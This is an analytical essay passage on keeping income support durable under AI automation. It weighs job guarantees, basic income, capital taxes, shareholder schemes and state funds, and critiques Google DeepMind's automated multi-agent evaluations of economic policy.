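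Trammell and Ho begin their explanation with a rich man who cheats on his taxes. Other taxpayers fund the courts that make him pay, and they pay partly to avoid facing the same courts themselves. The arrangement lasts as long as everyone expects the others to keep to it, and it doesn't require the recipients to work. Trammell and Ho also see why people might want a stronger guarantee, since a shock or a new agreement among the wealthy could change what everyone expects.

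Bruenig (2026) is more confident, arguing in *AI could destroy the labor market* that the most boring and well-established social democratic policies can handle AI's effects on the distribution of income. The Argument's *We may miss the sweatshops* adds that scarcity now limits such policies, partly because voters worry that high taxes and generous benefits will discourage work, a worry that should fade if machines do the work.

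The usual answer is that workers support pensioners. Workers pay for pensions, expect to receive them later, and outnumber retired people at elections. A politician who attacks pensions therefore offends the people who keep the economy running. Under full automation, the recipients would have no workers to support them.

The part of this answer about votes is weak. If workers outnumber pensioners and still choose to support them, that is evidence of voters' goodwill or self-interest, not of economic need. People who lived on a universal payment would be the majority, so they would not have to rely on other voters' goodwill.

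The part about money is stronger. The people who pay for pensions are largely the same people who collect them later in life. Under full automation, a small group of owners would fund payments to nearly everyone else and would never expect to need them. Democracies do tax small groups heavily, and the top 1% of American earners pay about 40% of federal income tax. But those earners cannot do without everyone else's work.

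Recipients with fewer allies than pensioners already do worse. Supplemental Security Income, the US benefit for elderly and disabled people with very little money, had a savings limit of $2,000 for a single recipient as of 2025, and Congress had not raised it since 1989. Neither group is needed for its labor, but the pensioners who defeated a cut in 1981 were numerous and organized, and they believed they had earned their benefits.

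That belief might help a job guarantee more than a cash transfer. Bruenig cites a 2026 poll by Blue Rose Research in which 54% of Americans wanted the government to respond to unemployment from AI by creating good-paying jobs, while 17% favored direct income support. Voters might defend a public worker's wage longer than a payment to someone at home, even if neither person's work was needed. This advantage would depend on other people's opinion of the worker, which could change if her work came to look useless.

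Pensions also cannot show whether democracy would survive, because every pensioner lives in a country that runs on other people's labor. The political scientists Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi found in 1997 that democracies hardly ever collapse once a country is rich, which supports Trammell and Ho. But nearly all of those countries had grown rich through their people's work, so their stability could reflect either wealth or the need for workers, and full automation would separate the two for the first time.

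Under partial automation, pensions give good reason to think that governments would keep supporting people they don't need. Under full automation, it would matter more whether a majority of voters could still get officials, courts and police to collect taxes from the owners of the machines. In Acemoglu and Robinson's account, rioters wanted the vote because they knew their power would fade when they went home. Workers who can still strike are in a similar position if machines are about to replace them, so a promise of jobs or cash is worth more to them if a later government would find it hard to break.

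## Designs that would give recipients more power

A government can make a promise harder to break by letting people sue over it, writing it into the constitution, or handing over the assets that pay for it. Each method restrains some officials but not others, so it matters who could undo any improvement to either policy. For example, a judge can order a village clerk to compensate a laborer, but can do nothing for her once parliament has repealed the law.

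### Making refusal expensive

India's lawmakers intended MGNREGA's unemployment allowance to enforce the right to a job. States owed it to applicants who were not offered work within 15 days, but they almost never paid it. The officials who had failed to find the work also decided whether the allowance was due. States paid it mostly where activists had helped laborers apply together and insist on dated receipts.

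In the earlier example, a day of work cost a state 50 rupees under MGNREGA, and refusing it cost 75 in allowance. If the state pays the allowance for only one refusal in a hundred, each refusal costs it less than a rupee on average. Refusing would cost more than providing the work only if the state paid for more than two refusals in three. Under VB-G RAM G, the state pays at least 200 rupees toward a day of work in most of the country, so an allowance of 75 would not deter it from refusing, even if it paid every time.

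India tried automatic compensation for late wages. After 15 days, workers were due an extra 0.05% of the unpaid amount per day, calculated by the program's software. On a week's wages of 1,800 rupees, that was less than one rupee a day. The software also stopped counting days when the state sent the payment order, so it excluded any delay in the central government's release of the money. Local officials could reject the amount it calculated.

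A stronger rule would count the waiting period from the day a worker applies by phone or at a post office. Unless officials could show that they had offered her a job, it would presume that they had refused her work and pay her the full wage. Where officials failed to provide work, the job guarantee would become an unemployment benefit at the public wage, which is at least as good a fallback as the job when she bargains with a landowner. Some clerks and villagers would prefer the benefit to the work, however, and could agree to skip the job and split the money. A full wage of 300 rupees would also be too little to deter a state from refusing work if it had used up its allocation and would have to pay 500 rupees for the day's work.

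Few laborers can hire a lawyer to recover a few hundred rupees, so a right to sue is useful mainly if unions and campaign groups can bring one case for thousands of people. Courts are also better at ordering a fixed payment than at making a government organize a program. Irene Grootboom won a landmark case in 2000 under South Africa's constitutional right of access to adequate housing, but she still had no house when she died in 2008. A legislature can also cut or abolish the compensation by an ordinary vote.

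### Work that other people would defend

MGNREGA gave village assemblies a large role in choosing projects. This could give workers allies, because villagers who asked for a well are more likely to complain if work on it stops. But the largest landowners may dominate an assembly and choose a road to their own fields.

Since 2017, a French program for "zero long-term unemployment" areas has let local committees choose work that nonprofit companies then hire residents to do. The work must not compete with existing businesses or public services. This rule protects people who already have jobs, but it steers the new jobs toward work that the town had managed without and could presumably manage without again during a strike.

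Placing job guarantee workers in services that people depend on, such as lunch delivery, would give the workers more leverage. But it conflicts with Minsky's idea of a workforce that shrinks when private hiring recovers, because people still need those services in a boom. A town could hire permanent staff to deliver the lunches and use job guarantee workers for extra visits, but then the permanent staff would have most of the leverage.

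Workers who do essential work can still lose a strike. In 1981 President Reagan fired more than 11,000 striking air traffic controllers, while supervisors and military controllers kept most flights going. American law has barred federal employees from striking since 1947. If a job guarantee made its workers federal employees, they would need an exception to strike legally, and Congress could later repeal that exception.

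Elected worker representatives could help with problems that local managers control, such as a foreman's favoritism or a failed face check. They could not have stopped the WPA's 130-hour rule, which came from Washington. A shared union contract might do more. If the same agreement covered carers in guaranteed jobs and carers at the county hospital, a government that wanted to cut the first group's pay would have to fight both groups. The WPA's craftsmen had something close to this until Congress ended their union hourly rates.

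### Protecting a cash payment

In 2016, 77% of Swiss voters rejected a constitutional basic income. The proposed amendment said the payment should let everyone live in dignity, but left the amount and the funding to ordinary law. Parliament could therefore have set a low payment, leaving those who opposed it to argue about the meaning of dignity. Fixing the amount in the constitution would be clearer, but inflation could erode the payment's value, and a collapse in revenue could make it unaffordable.

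A basic income could be protected the way California protects school funding. Since 1988 the state's constitution has guaranteed schools a minimum amount of money under a formula, which the legislature can suspend for a year by a two-thirds vote. Legislators have done so in bad budget years. The same rule would let just over a third of legislators in either chamber block a cut to a basic income, and would force those who wanted the cut to vote for it openly. A federal amendment needs two-thirds of both houses of Congress and the approval of 38 states, so it would be very hard to adopt and to repeal. Even if adopted, it would protect recipients only while officials obeyed the courts, as Kuwait's suspended constitution shows.

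The choice of index also matters more when AI is making the economy much richer. A universal payment of $12,000 is 12% of an average income of $100,000. If average income grows fivefold after inflation and the payment only keeps up with prices, the payment falls to 2.4% of average income. Recipients can still buy the same goods as before, but they will have trouble competing with richer people for anything scarce, such as land or a politician's attention.

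Growiec and colleagues therefore favor a basic income tied to income from capital and funded by taxes on it. They expect the owners of computing hardware and robots to receive a growing share of all income, approaching 100% under full automation. Suppose that has happened, and the government taxes capital income at a rate t and divides the money equally. A person who owns k times the average amount of capital ends up with

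(1 − t)k + t

times the average income. Someone who owns nothing has k = 0 and so receives t. At a tax rate of 30%, she gets 30% of the average income, however fast the economy grows. Her payment would also fall in a stock market crash or a recession, so a government might base it on several years' average, as Alaska's formula did.

Legislators may still be able to decide the size of payments that come from a fund. Alaska's constitution protects the Permanent Fund's principal but not the dividend, so the legislature could shrink the dividend. To prevent such cuts, a constitutional amendment would have to protect the rule for paying people as well as the money in the fund.

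### Receiving income and holding a vote

A government could also give people the capital itself. If everyone received an equal stake in 30% of all capital, a person with nothing else would have 30% of the average income, as with the tax. Growiec and colleagues call this universal basic capital and consider it about as promising as a basic income funded by capital taxes. Such a scheme would start from a very unequal distribution. They cite US Gini coefficients of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and more than 0.9 for publicly traded stock, on a scale where 0 means everyone has the same amount and 1 means one person has everything.

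The two schemes differ in who controls the companies. Trammell and Ho rank proposals for sharing AI's gains by how much control over capital each would give people. The table follows their order, from least control to most, but its last column is not part of their ranking.

| Scheme | What people receive | Their control over companies | Who could end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Gifts from the owners | None | The owners |
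| Universal basic income | Cash raised by taxes | Votes for politicians who tax and regulate | The legislature |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Cash or services from a state-owned fund | The state also votes as a shareholder | The legislature, or whoever runs the fund |
| Universal basic capital | Their own shares | Each person votes as a shareholder | A government that seizes or heavily taxes the shares |
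| Basic capital with kill switches | Shares, plus a device that controls some equipment | Each person can shut some machines down | Whoever can disable the devices |

In theory, philanthropy could last if robot owners refused to deal with any owner who stopped giving. Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes relying on this. One advantage of shares over taxes is that shareholders still receive dividends if a company moves abroad, whereas the government may no longer be able to tax it.

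They include kill switches to show how far direct control could go, and accept that devices able to destroy critical infrastructure would be immensely risky. But kill switches are the only scheme in the table that replaces withdrawal power. An unhappy shareholder can vote against the managers or sell her shares, but the machines keep running either way. With a kill switch, she could stop some of them, as a striker stops her own work.

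Shares can also provide income without a vote. Alphabet, Google's parent company, sells some shares of this kind. A government could give them to every citizen without changing who controls the company. Even voting shares may give citizens little power if people hold them separately. Suppose citizens own 30% of a company's votes and only one in ten of them takes part. They cast 3% of the votes, so a founder with 15% outvotes them.

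A state fund with the same 30% could vote it all as one block. Trammell and Ho acknowledge that a democratic fund that used its votes aggressively might give citizens more control over companies than scattered individual shares would. A state fund would also give great power to whoever appointed its managers. Under Bernie Sanders's plan, a public fund would own half the stock of the biggest AI companies. If those shares carried ordinary votes, a president who controlled the fund could pressure the companies as their largest owner as well as their regulator.

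Malaysia's state fund, 1MDB, lost billions of dollars to fraud while the prime minister, Najib Razak, chaired its advisory board, and courts later convicted him of corruption. Politicians could also use a state fund to run businesses. Norway guards against this by limiting its fund to 10% of the voting shares in any one company, but the limit also keeps the fund from giving citizens much control over those businesses. Alternatively, the fund could hold the shares while each citizen directs a portion of the votes. This would make it harder for politicians to vote the fund's shares as a single bloc, but low turnout would again be a problem.

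People could spend a basic income on shares, so a government needs a reason to make that choice for them. Trammell and Ho give three possible reasons. People used to living on wages may save too little, and a large fund may invest more cheaply than millions of small savers can. Widespread ownership may also protect people other than the owner, because it makes it harder for a few rich people to dominate politics. The third reason is the best case for restricting sales, because a person who sells her shares gets the full price while everyone else loses a little protection.

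In the early 1990s, Russia gave citizens vouchers that they could exchange for shares in state companies or sell freely. Many people who needed cash sold theirs cheaply, and ownership soon became concentrated. The United States restricted sales when it settled the land claims of Alaska Natives in 1971. Congress created corporations owned by the Native people of each region, gave each eligible person 100 voting shares, and banned the sale of those shares for 20 years. Before the ban expired, Congress extended it indefinitely but let each corporation's shareholders vote to lift it.

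The ban kept control with the original owners and their heirs, but people born after the law passed got no shares unless they inherited them or existing shareholders chose to issue more. A national scheme would need a rule for newborns. It would also have to stop people from signing away their future dividends for a loan, because the lender would get the income even if the borrower kept the shares. Trammell and Ho suggest a similar limit on borrowing against a basic income.

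Giving workers a share in their companies might also slow automation a little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that it would correct part of the excess automation in their model, whereas a tax on capital income would not.

Brookings lists public wealth funds and broad stock ownership among the proposals now being debated in the US. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* mentions basic income, sovereign wealth models and sharing equity as possible responses to unprecedented unemployment, though the company says it is less certain about the right answers in that scenario. A company that proposes to share equity should say whether the shares would carry votes.

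### A cash floor with an optional job

The Week's *Why America needs both a UBI and a job guarantee* argues that each policy fills a gap in the other. Cash reaches people who are too old or ill to take a public job, or who look after children, while the job guarantee sets a standard for private employers, which cash cannot do.

In the worked example, cash of 40 raised the worker's private wage to 93, and a guaranteed job at 60 raised it to 119. If she has both, and the public job pays 60 on top of the cash, her private wage rises to about 122 and her total income to 162. Her wage is only about 3 higher than with the job guarantee alone, but she gains more from being able to refuse the public job too and live on 60 from the cash and odd jobs. This option meets much of Widerquist's objection to a job guarantee.

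A finance ministry might prefer to count the cash toward the public wage. Someone in the public job would still have 60, but that would be only 20 more than they would get by staying at home. Since this is no more than odd jobs add, the private wage would fall back to 93, its level without a job guarantee.

Counting the cash toward the public wage would also save little in the United States. Paying every adult $12,000 and providing 17 million guaranteed jobs would together cost $4.4 trillion, more than four-fifths of federal revenue. The offset would save $12,000 per job, or about $0.2 trillion, less than 5% of the total.

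The net cost is much lower, at about $1.5 trillion, or more than a quarter of federal revenue. This figure adds Widerquist's net estimate for a basic income to the cost of the jobs and subtracts the tax those workers would pay. It is rough because Widerquist used 2017 prices and nobody knows how many people would take the jobs. Halving the cash to $6,000 a year would cut the gross total to $2.8 trillion, but few people could refuse a public job on $500 a month.

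The combination is therefore possible in a rich country, but only with a very large tax increase. The Week proposes starting with the jobs, partly because a guarantee paying $25,000 plus health benefits would cost less than some existing programs. That wage is less than half the pay in Ayanna Pressley's resolution, so it would also put less pressure on private employers. According to the article, voters who felt more secure at work would become more generous toward people who are not working, though this is an optimistic guess. Automation is another reason to start with the jobs, because they can raise private pay only while private employers are hiring.

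AI might eventually make the cash easier to afford. *The MOSAIC Model for Universal High Income* (Basic Income Earth Network, 2026) describes two mild measures that would capture about a quarter of the "AI dividend". According to the paper, this would fund a lower-middle-class income for everyone, even with very high unemployment. If the dividend means the extra output that AI makes possible, the claim depends on its size. If the government collected a quarter of the gain, AI would need to add 44% to output to fund a payment worth 11% of today's output, or roughly $12,000 per adult. At ordinary growth of 2% a year, the economy takes about 18 years to grow that much.

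### Google DeepMind's evaluations

Two works from Google DeepMind compare many of these policies. In one, *Economic Policy for AGI*, Jacobs and Imas (2026) assess eleven policies for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities. They judge each policy on agency and democratic empowerment, welfare and resilience, durability across scenarios, and feasibility. Scoring agency separately from welfare is a good choice because a check may keep someone fed without giving her any say over anything. Both economists work for Google DeepMind, and their essay appears on the site of its new DeepMind Institute. The institute says its essays should not be read as Google's official view, according to *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026).

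*Economic Policy for AGI*, a Google DeepMind research paper, covers 24 labor, welfare and tax policies. Its scenarios range from mild disruption to an economy with no human labor. The paper recommends introducing policies in phases on a "least regret" basis, with a negative income tax as the main policy and industrial policy for particular sectors supporting it.

In decision theory, a least-regret choice minimizes the largest possible shortfall from the best available option. Some invented scores out of ten illustrate this.

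| Policy | Partial automation | Full automation | Worst shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job guarantee | 9 | 3 | 5 |
| Universal payment | 4 | 8 | 5 |
| Negative income tax | 7 | 7 | 2 |

The negative income tax scores highest overall here, although it is not the best policy in either future. Choosing by overall score is sensible when nobody knows which future is coming, and a negative income tax does pay out more as earnings fall. But the result depends on what the scores measure. The paper's stated aims are to secure consumer welfare and spread the gains from technology. If the scores measured a worker's ability to quit next week, a negative income tax would score lower because the tax office would take time to learn that she had quit.

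The paper's assessments come from an automated multi-agent evaluation. In such evaluations, several AI systems rate each option, often in different roles or by criticizing one another's answers, and software combines the results. This makes it easy to compare 24 policies in many possible futures and can turn up objections that a single economist would miss. The method does not produce new evidence about how workers, employers or governments behave. The agents draw on existing writing, which covers poverty and work incentives far more than bargaining power under full automation.

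Agreement among the agents should not add much confidence, because ten agents built on one model are closer to one opinion repeated ten times than to ten independent economists. The recommendation deserves about as much weight as a careful literature review by a company with an interest in how governments tax AI. The method would deserve more weight if agents like these could predict the unpublished results of policy trials.
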